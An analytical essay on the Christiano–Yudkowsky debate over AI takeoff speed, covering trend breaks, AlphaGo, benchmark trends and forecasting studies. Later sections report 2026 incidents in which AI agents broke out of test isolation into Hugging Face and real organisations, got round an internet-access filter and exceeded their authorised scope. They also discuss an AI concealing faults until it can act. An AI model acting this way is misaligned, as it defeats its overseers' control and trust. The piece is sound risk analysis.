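Christiano and Yudkowsky differ most clearly on what happens after AI has doubled the pace of research. In the crossover table, research takes about ten months to go from twice the human pace to nine times. Christiano's view allows for a somewhat faster or slower climb, but people should be able to observe the stages. It would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view if a company went from a speed-up of less than 1.5 times to one of ten times within a few weeks, with no matching rise in its spending. Unlike the original bet on economic growth, this test could let him win before the end of the world, though perhaps not long before.

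A reliable estimate of the feedback's strength would provide another test. Christiano expects the strength to pass 1 well before takeoff, so a year or two of self-sustaining acceleration while people still control the world would be strong evidence for his view. If the first credible estimate above 1 came only weeks before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile would have been a good guide.

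Christiano also predicted in 2022 that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion. He seems likely to be right about the lower figure, because Anthropic's revenue alone is running at about $81 billion a year and AI has not yet produced a sustained doubling. If a laboratory doubled its research pace with a type of AI that earned almost nothing elsewhere, that AI would be the weird prototype that Yudkowsky described.

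A jump could also come from a change in policy. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Even if those abilities had grown smoothly, research would speed up abruptly because people would start using abilities that had gone unused. An observer would need to check for such a delay before treating the speedup as evidence of a threshold in intelligence.

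To apply any of these tests, outsiders need better measurements than the share of work that AI leads. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) suggests a more direct criterion: for several generations, each system should help build a successor that needs less effort than it did to make an advance of similar size. Companies could check this by recording how much human effort and computing each generation needed for a similar gain. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to run randomised trials of how much more research people complete with a more capable model, and to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. If companies published such figures for several generations, observers could see whether each speed-up had led to the next, and how long it had taken.

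## Whether measured AI progress shows jumps

Test scores are the most direct way to check whether AI moves through the range of human performance in steps or leaps over much of it, because they don't depend on how quickly firms adopt a system or how much investors will pay for it. But it is hard to decide how big a step has to be to count as a leap.

### Sizing a break in years

A trend break is a step much larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts. AI Impacts measures its size in years by dividing the step by the earlier yearly rate and subtracting the time that actually passed. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year when an invention took it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the break is 95 years.

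AI Impacts calls a break moderate if it exceeds ten years and large if it exceeds a hundred. It calls a break robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

Measuring a jump by how many years early it came makes ships comparable with explosives, but the result depends on which earlier trend the analyst chooses. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with an exponential trend in ship size, it was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

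### Breaks in the history of technology

AI Impacts examined 38 technology trends for sudden jumps, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. It found jumps of more than ten years in 20 trends and of more than a hundred years in 15. In 12 trends (32%), at least one jump of more than a hundred years was also robust. Ten events caused all of these large, robust jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes each event. The table lists five of them, with a reason why each looks less abrupt when viewed another way.

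| Event | Measure | Size of break | From another angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 years | A ship was still faster for messages of over about 1,400 words |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years | Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 years | They were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive energy |
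| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years | Anyone comparing rockets with aircraft could plausibly have predicted it |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 years | A related material had broken the record a year earlier |

Thresholds explain several of these breaks. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a good ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft speed and range then improved gradually for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. The record jumped when range reached about 1,600 miles, because all those gains in speed then counted at once, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

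Christiano and Yudkowsky had made similar arguments about the atomic bomb. Christiano saw it as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. He thought the Manhattan Project would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to greatly increase the destruction each dollar could buy. Yudkowsky replied that someone could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons also looked like a continuation of past trends. AI Impacts' two measures support both of them, since energy per unit of weight jumped by a factor of over 2,000 but cost per unit of energy may not have improved.

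The 32% figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It collected around ninety suggestions, many from friends, online questions and a reward for good examples. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found 12 big breaks among 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the count's author supposed, the figure would be 8%. The historical data are also poor, though Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

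The 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 breaks each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that more closely measured a product's overall performance had only two breaks in total, neither large. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. In a discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra contrasted the cost of travelling a mile, which many people try hard to reduce, with the height an aircraft can reach, which almost nobody tries to improve. But Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question, so the study doesn't confirm Christiano's view.

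Rob Bensinger doubted that any of this bears on AI. He argued that whether some undiscovered algorithm can do science as well as a person is a fact about the world, and that bridge lengths provide almost no evidence about it. Carl Shulman answered that the record shows how lumpy useful ideas tend to be. When thousands or millions of people contribute, individual insights mostly average out, as they have in computer science. He concluded that a huge algorithmic leap just as AI begins to speed up its own development would be a "separate, additional miracle".

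Yudkowsky compared Shulman's approach to standing near the dawn of humanity and using how high various species fly to calculate how surprising it would be for one to leave the atmosphere. His objection is partly right, since a general record of inventions can't rule out an unusual one. But that record is a reason to start with a low probability of a huge leap and to ask for evidence specific to AI.

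### AlphaGo

The study included two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years' progress in either. It left out Go, the case people argue about most. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016.

Yudkowsky argued in his commentary (Yudkowsky and Christiano) that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go. He said that all its parts had predecessors, but that those predecessors wouldn't form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

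In a September 2021 chat recorded in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to calculate the size of the jump in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was close to the trend on this measure. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned entirely by playing against itself, was about eight stones stronger than that AlphaGo. Christiano guessed that DeepMind was then five or six years ahead.

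Yudkowsky distrusted the stones. Someone might have searched through possible measures afterwards until they found one that made the result look predictable, he said, and the obvious choice was Elo. Elo is a rating system for players in which a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one. Christiano replied that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he repeated the calculation in Elo:

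- AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
- Earlier progress had been about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress.
- Five years had passed, which left a break of 11 years.
- He took off at least two years for more powerful hardware during play, and some more because a program's games against itself exaggerate differences in strength.

This gave him seven to nine years, and his overall best guess was ten, which he acknowledged was "just a lot bigger than 5".

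In January 2016, Yudkowsky had described the victory over Fan Hui as a break of at least a decade. The two men's figures are for different versions of the program, but they are similar, and both are close to AI Impacts' ten-year boundary. They disagree mainly about the cause.

Christiano attributes the break to DeepMind's investment in a neglected problem. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee Sedol, gives this some support. Brundage pointed out that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. Extra hardware alone raised its rating from about 2,200, an amateur's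 level, to well over 3,000, a professional's level.

There had also been some warning. Facebook's program had risen by two or three ranks within a few months, as Go programmers began to use neural networks. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier programs, had expected that programs would need another decade to beat top players. But in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years. Brundage noted that Yamashita was off by only one year.

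Investment explains much of the break, but not all of it. Christiano subtracted only a few years for hardware when he calculated AlphaGo Zero's lead, so better methods and a larger team must account for most of the rest. A measure can jump because someone suddenly decides to spend money on improving it. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, may be another example. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building.

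AlphaGo is good evidence that a neglected ability can improve suddenly when a well-funded lab starts working on it. It supports a discontinuous takeoff only if the decisive AI ability is also neglected beforehand, as Yudkowsky expects it to be, with a prototype developed outside the main line of research.

### Chess and the width of the human range

Chess had many more developers than Go, and better records. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play thousands of games on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The biggest departure was a jump equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. It came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at about the same time.

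Yudkowsky had tentatively guessed that chess ratings would jump a little with IBM's Deep Blue in the 1990s and again when neural networks arrived. The list shows neither jump. It could easily have missed Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, but it includes later programs that use neural networks. Adrien (2024) reported that LC0, a neural-network program, was only four points from Stockfish, which relies mainly on fast calculation. Adrien also reported that the top rating still followed the earlier linear trend, so a radically new method more or less continued the trend in this crowded field.

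Because progress was steady, people also had a long time to watch chess programs overtake them. AI Impacts estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several tasks.

| Task | Start and end of the range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
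| Recognising images in the ImageNet collection | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The Go figure comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and the chess and StarCraft figures come from AI Impacts. The short time for images comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). It covers a much narrower range of skill, because even an untrained person has spent a lifetime recognising objects. AI also crossed the human range quickly in Atari games. Brundage thought AI had been roughly at the human level only around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 its average score was about six times a person's.

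These times suggest that progress came in visible steps, but they exaggerate how much warning people had as programs neared the level of the best humans. For most of the 30 years, Go programs played like weak or middling amateurs. By Christiano's account they were strong amateurs in 2012, and five years later they were better than any human.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers many abilities, whereas a game tests only one. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year.

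The step to o1-preview in September 2024 looks most like a jump. o1-preview was the first model OpenAI released that was trained to reason at length before answering. The step equaled roughly one and a half years of progress at the preceding rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

Other scores on the index put an upper limit on the size of the jump. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the full version of o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. If all 16.5 points had come in a single day, the jump would have equaled about 2.1 years of progress at the earlier rate of 8 points a year. For it to equal ten years of progress or more, the earlier rate would have to have been no more than 1.65 points a year, about a fifth of the actual rate.

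Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, at 167. The table compares each rise with the rate for its period.

| From | To | Rise in points | Expected rise | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, December 2024 | 16.5 | 14.0, at 8 a year | 4 months ahead |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 7.7 | 10.0, at 15 a year | 2 months behind |
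| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 17.0 | 16.3, at 15 a year | Under a month ahead |

The later models are close to a straight line that is steeper than the old one. With a steeper slope, the lead over the old trend keeps growing, whereas after a jump, progress returns to its old rate and the lead stays at a fixed number of years. Against the old trend of 8 points a year, measured from GPT-4, o1 was 0.3 years ahead, GPT-5 was 0.6 and GPT-6 Astra was 1.7. Most of that lead built up after o1, so progress mainly accelerated rather than jumped.

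Breaks and changes of rate often occur together. Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 historical trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a break. For example, record superconductor temperatures had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the break in 1987, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A small step followed by faster progress, as with o1-preview, would fit this pattern.

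The ten-year standard is too coarse for AI. At 8 points a year, a ten-year break would be 80 points, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A company that suddenly got two years ahead of its rivals might have a decisive advantage, but AI Impacts' method wouldn't count that as even a moderate break. The index rules out a leap as large as the telegraph's, but smaller leaps could still matter a great deal.

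### Why a test score can leap

Scores on some individual tests have risen far more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% that day with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory, but only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, because it comes from the standard set-up.

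A score that can't go below 0% or above 100% will distort steady progress. An ability can improve for a long time while the score stays near zero, and then the score can rise very quickly through the middle of the range. One way to correct for this is to use the odds of success, which are 1 to 199 at a score of 0.5%.

Suppose the odds triple every month. The score would then be 1.5% after one month, 4% after two, 12% after three, 29% after four and 55% after five. Starting from late March, this curve gives about 29% in late July and 64% in early September, close to the real scores. The results are therefore consistent with an underlying ability that rose smoothly, though very fast. They don't prove it, because many curves can fit three points and the tripling rate was chosen to match them.

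The test also had no earlier trend, so AI Impacts' method can't be used to measure the size of a break. Companies may have started working on this kind of problem only when the test appeared. If so, Christiano's explanation for AlphaGo would also account for part of the rise.

Changing the scale of a graph can remove a real jump as easily as a false one, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the stones. The best protection is to use a scale that people chose for other reasons. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) makes this argument for chess. Steady progress in Elo is a straight line, but it looks explosive on an exponential version of the same ratings. Elo is the more natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI takeoff, and the US federation sets its player classes at 200-point intervals.

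Near a benchmark's upper limit, scores can instead make steady progress look like a slowdown. In *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) first concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim because accuracy was approaching 100%, so gains had to get smaller. On a logarithmic scale of errors, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. AI Impacts estimated that this jump was equivalent to only a few years of progress at the earlier rate, based on just two years of earlier data.

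### Time horizons and cyber tasks

METR's time horizon, unlike a percentage score, has no upper limit in principle. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, at 50% reliability. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

Its later figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The rise from GPT-5 is 1.75 doublings, which should take about 156 days at the recent rate or 343 days at the slower long-run rate. It took about six months, so Claude Opus 4.6 would be about five months ahead of the long-run trend. As on Epoch's index, progress has sped up, but the steps between models are modest.

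METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks, so it could miss a jump in the range where one would be most interesting. In May 2026, it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would be hard to distinguish from one with a horizon of 200 hours. The limits of ARC-AGI-3 can have the opposite effect and make smooth progress look like a jump.

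Progress in cybersecurity has been less steady. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models had done better on its hacking tasks than the earlier trend predicted. An index that averages many subjects can stay on trend while one subject rises above its own trend. A smooth average is less reassuring if that subject is hacking, which matters more for safety than most of the others. But with so many tests in use, a few should be above trend at any time, and AI companies have been working hard on the coding skills that hacking requires.

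### What each side can claim

Christiano can point to broad measures that many people work to improve, which have risen without large breaks. Chess ratings did so for decades, and Epoch's index and METR's time horizons have done so since 2023, as far as the measurements can show. This supports Christiano less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky also expected published scores to keep rising steadily as researchers aimed at them. Large breaks are also rare. In AI Impacts' study, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust break in a given year, so almost any theory would predict three and a half years without one.

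Yudkowsky can cite AlphaGo as a jump, as well as the near doubling in the pace of AI progress on Epoch's index. His more important argument is that steady measured progress can still have sudden effects. He noted that DeepMind had an earlier AlphaFold, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He compared GPT-3 to a car that can handle 99% of road situations but is "economically almost worthless" because of the remaining 1%. On that view, a small gain in reliability could suddenly have a large effect, just as a little more range suddenly put aircraft ahead of ships.

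Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was "really dumb", not that it failed to cover every case. Coding assistants later earned billions of dollars while still making plenty of mistakes, which gives his view some support. That doesn't settle what happens with abilities that have little use when they are almost good enough, such as escaping human control.

Cotra described this remaining disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to improve itself to overwhelming power without human help. A weak system could never do it. In her summary, Yudkowsky expects the first systems that could do it to need a fairly short time, while Christiano expects them to need a long time and later systems to need less and less. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement and guessed that the time might halve every year.

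No existing test measures this. Christiano said nobody was building such a self-improving AI because it would be uselessly slow even if it worked. People could therefore miss the early part of the smooth decline he predicts unless someone tests for it.

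## What the results imply for views on alignment difficulty

Any conclusion about alignment drawn from these results depends on three claims. The first is that the results change how likely a discontinuous takeoff looks. The second is that the shape of takeoff affects how many weaker systems people can study, and how many failures they can correct, before someone builds a system that could overpower them. The third is that those corrections make later systems safer. Yudkowsky doubts that the corrections would be enough, so his view of the danger hardly depends on the shape of takeoff. Someone with more confidence in them has a reason to care whether takeoff is continuous.

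### From the results to the shape of takeoff

The results are mixed. The Olympiad gold favoured Yudkowsky's forecast, while the growth of AI revenue and the gradual automation of AI research fit Christiano's better. Progress on broad measures of AI ability has sped up without a large break, and the test based on world output is unresolved.

Christiano's planned increase from 30% to 50% in his probability of a hard takeoff took only the Olympiad gold into account. Someone who also counts AI revenue could lower their probability instead. If the Olympiad result favours a discontinuous takeoff by 1.5 to 1 and AI revenue favours a continuous one by 2 to 1, together they favour continuity by 4 to 3, which lowers a 30% belief in discontinuity to about 24%. Both ratios are rough and rest on slightly different definitions of a discontinuous takeoff, so the 24% is only illustrative.

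### Whether earlier systems make later ones safer

A simple model with invented numbers separates how hard alignment is from how many attempts people get at it. Suppose AI systems share a fault in their goals that would be catastrophic in a powerful system. In each weaker generation, the fault has some chance of showing up in a way people survive, and developers then have some chance of really removing it. In the table, developers get one generation to learn from in a discontinuous takeoff and six in a continuous one.

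| Chance that the fault shows up | Chance that developers then remove it | Fault survives one generation | Fault survives six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 95% | 74% |
| 0% | Any | 100% | 100% |

More generations help a lot in the top row but not at all in the bottom row, where the fault appears only in systems strong enough to win. The model favors continuity in one respect, because it counts each generation as an independent chance. If developers misunderstand the fault in the same way every time, later generations add less.

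The Olympiad result is, at best, evidence about the number of generations. It provides very little evidence about whether faults show up early or whether developers can remove them, which is most of what people mean by alignment difficulty.

A jump in ability could itself make alignment harder. If a single new idea suddenly gave AI much broader abilities, safety methods tested on earlier, less general systems might stop working. Yudkowsky expects something like this. But the gold medals of 2025 add little support for his view, because they came from language models of a familiar general kind that were only modestly ahead of their predecessors.

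### A worked example

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if takeoff is discontinuous and 15% if it is continuous. If they think a discontinuous takeoff is 30% likely, their overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 15%, or 25.5%. If they come to think it is 50% likely, their overall estimate rises to 32.5%.

The table compares this person with two others. All the estimates of catastrophe are invented, and the 20-point shift in belief is the upper end of what Christiano announced.

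| Catastrophe if discontinuous | Catastrophe if continuous | Overall, at 30% belief in discontinuity | Overall, at 50% belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 25.5% | 32.5% | 7 points up |
| 95% | 90% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 1 point up |
| 20% | 30% | 27% | 25% | 2 points down |

The change is the shift in belief multiplied by the difference between the two risks. In the top row, that is 20% of 35 points, or 7 points. The second person's estimate barely changes because they expect disaster either way. Someone might hold the views in the bottom row if they feared that a gradual takeoff would let many careless groups build dangerous systems.

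Smaller shifts in belief have correspondingly smaller effects. If the Olympiad raises belief in discontinuity only to 39%, the estimate in the top row rises from 25.5% to just under 29%. If the revenue also counts and the belief falls to 24%, that estimate drops by about two points.

In the model with one or six generations, the first two people disagree about how likely each generation is to remove the fault. One person's estimate falls from 50% to 15% over the five extra generations, which implies about a 21% chance per generation. The other's falls from 95% to 90%, which implies about a 1% chance. No plausible result from a mathematics contest could settle a disagreement that large.

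The Olympiad result could also change someone's estimate of the danger by changing when they expect transformative AI. Christiano thought a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 40% if transformative AI arrives by 2040 and 20% if it arrives later. The same shift in timing would then raise their overall estimate from 25% to 28%, because researchers would have fewer years to work on alignment, not because the problem would be harder. They can't simply add these three percentage points to the seven from the first example, since early arrival and discontinuity are probably correlated.

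### Why Yudkowsky expects the same ending

In his 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky repeatedly imagined that takeoff might be more gradual than he expected and concluded that this wouldn't save anyone. In one example, a company sells a superhuman translator for six months before AGI arrives and makes a lot of money. In another, persuasive AI on Twitter convinces voters and politicians in a few rich countries to open their borders and allow more housing, and the world economy doubles in four years. He said of both, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." The next day, he considered a world in which AGI comes from many small innovations by competing firms, as in chip manufacturing, and thought everyone would die there too.

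One of his reasons is that good behaviour in a weak system may mean very little. He expected an early AI to understand part of its situation and avoid some actions that its operators would detect and dislike. In his main scenario, the pleased operators conclude that the AI knows what they consider bad. But the AI may only be waiting for a better opportunity, so the operators don't see the fault.

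He also considered operators who recognise the danger, back off and try to align the system. He called this dying with an unrealistic amount of dignity. He expected them to fail, and somebody else to go ahead if they then refused to continue.

Another reason is that the useful systems that are supposed to come first might themselves be dangerous. Yudkowsky thought this was true of any AI that could transform the world quickly despite resistance from officials. With more computing power, it could improve itself until it was overwhelmingly powerful, and its developers would in effect be relying on a request that it not do so. He therefore expected sensible developers to hold back until they could also prevent others from ending the world. If that took much longer than six months, or if rivals had the same technology, one of the rivals would build a system that ended it.

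He didn't expect society to use a warning well, either. His example was Covid-19, when regulators kept to their leisurely pace and governments weren't hurrying to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their own doses. He noted that this point wasn't specific to hard or soft takeoff.

Some of these reasons depend on the shape of takeoff more than others. A fault that an AI deliberately conceals could survive any number of generations. The argument about rivals looks weaker if takeoff lasts for years, because companies and governments would have more time to reach an agreement and more failures to show one another. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to doubt that any particular warning will be enough, but he can hold views like those in the second row only if he thinks nearly all warnings will fail.

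### What Christiano expects from earlier systems

Christiano thinks people will first encounter the danger in a slower form. In his 2018 essay, he expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Researchers would then be working on systems much like the dangerous ones, and wouldn't have to convince anyone that the subject was serious.

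He also thought other powerful systems would already exist. If an AI could give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a rival could have gained a large military advantage earlier and for less money. By the time an AI capable of conquering the world of 2021 arrived, other people would therefore have AI that was nearly as strong.

Yudkowsky objected that this assumes away the problem. Rivals can rely on their own AI for protection only if they have aligned it, and he thought Christiano was assuming that everyone could easily align the most powerful system they could build. This is a serious objection to relying on a balance of power, but a weaker one to learning from early failures, since researchers can learn something from a misaligned system if they catch it.

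People who agree about the shape of takeoff can still disagree about the danger. During the 2021 discussions, Cotra mentioned that Carl Shulman gave a higher probability of doom than Christiano, although both expected smooth progress.

### What they have said since

In 2022, Christiano listed what a gold would and wouldn't teach him, and he didn't include how hard alignment is. In the discussion under his announcement of the bet, neither he nor Yudkowsky said that a gold would change his view of alignment. In 2025, Christiano looked back on his forecast and wrote about the difficulty of the problems and the speed of progress.

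Yudkowsky's position in 2025 was as stark as before. That year, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title includes no exception for a gradual takeoff. In a blog post of the same name about a draft of the book, the computer scientist Aaronson explains that "it" means sufficiently powerful AI. He summarises Yudkowsky's long-standing warning as the claim that such an AI might kill everyone while pursuing whatever strange goal it ended up with.

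MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote *The Problem* independently of the book and published it a month earlier, a few weeks after the Olympiad. *The Problem* treats recent progress in machine learning mainly as evidence about when highly capable AI will arrive. MIRI was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

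An exchange under *The Problem* shows that the shape of takeoff still matters somewhat to people close to Yudkowsky's view. A commenter who put the chance of AI takeover at about 35% objected that a world with roughly human-level AI systems would differ from today's in several important ways. A respondent from MIRI's side agreed that slow or gradual progress would give a better chance of success to control research, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. But the respondent was more pessimistic about the commenter's plan, and said they both thought the process might be too fast and sloppy to save anyone. The respondent also said the criticism strengthened the case for rewriting the passage it addressed.

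The two sides agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about its size, which depends on what happens when early systems misbehave.

### The misbehaviour of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence on this than the Olympiad was. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test the month before. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 700 of some 1,200 had taken part. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

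OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got round a filter on its internet access. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

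On Christiano's view, these failures are useful precursors. They happened in systems too weak to take over, people survived them, and outside investigators could study the largest one in detail. The developers then made real sacrifices. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that companies needed to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

That doesn't fit one of Yudkowsky's 2021 forecasts. He had imagined that when the AI field began to feel crazy, people would nervously wonder in private whether he had been right, but nobody could say so in public. The companies also reacted better than in his main scenario, in which operators mistake early signs of trouble for good behaviour, and came closer to the dignified response he considered unrealistic. He gave no probabilities for either, so it is hard to say how much this should count against him.

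On Yudkowsky's view, the important question is whether the corrections worked. The September incident came after the August pause, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet solved the problem. Many of the measures companies describe after such incidents, including stricter isolation, make misbehaviour harder without changing what an AI is trying to do. OpenAI also restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the break-in. The accord six technology companies signed at the White House later that month was voluntary and had no legal force.

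Reported incidents are also a selected sample, because outsiders hear only about the failures that someone detects. If some systems already behaved well only because they expected to be caught, they would produce no incidents. The agents at Hugging Face don't seem to have been like that. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, which is a more ordinary fault than a plan to seize power.

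In terms of the model, events in 2026 are good evidence that some faults show up early. This makes the table's bottom row less likely to describe every fault, though it may still describe the most dangerous ones. There is much less evidence about whether developers can remove faults, and so far it is not very encouraging. Someone could therefore become more confident that warnings will come and less confident that people can act on them, yet barely change their overall estimate of the danger.

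### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether near-term events could bring people with very different views of AI risk closer together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, which had 22 participants, half sceptical and half worried. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

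Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

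The discussion did little to change participants' estimates. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, because they gave more weight to real demonstrations than to theory. If AI improved for years without such abilities appearing, the worried group would be reassured. The researchers still expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

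The near-term economic effects of AI, and progress in many of its abilities, didn't seem to be strong cruxes, so the Olympiad and AI revenue may not settle opinions about risk. The worried group's best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to these subjects than any of the 2021 bets, though a break-in during a test isn't the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown.

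The groups agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

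That difference of 405 years limits what we can learn from the study about Yudkowsky and Christiano. Both expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful fairly soon after it reaches human level, so the sceptics are in some ways closer to Robin Hanson than to either of them. A question that doesn't bring these groups' views closer might still divide two people who already agree that the danger is real.

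The study's 22 selected participants can't represent everyone with a view on AI, and the 5% was calculated from how they thought they would react, not from how they did react. The researchers also didn't know how the questions were correlated, so they couldn't tell how much several answers together would narrow the disagreement. They pointed out that a single question was never likely to narrow it much, since people who disagreed about something so decisive would probably have moved closer already. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, so a surprising event could have a larger effect once a few respected people had reacted to it.

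Readers of the study disagreed about which group had more reason to change its view. One argued that the worried group's failure to persuade forecasters with good records strongly suggests that the case for catastrophe is too long and complicated to trust. Another thought the worried group needed complicated arguments because it was predicting a break with history, whereas the sceptics could simply point out that nothing like this had happened before. A third noted that the worried group didn't see its own case as the complicated one. The group's summary described survival as the outcome that required many things to go right.

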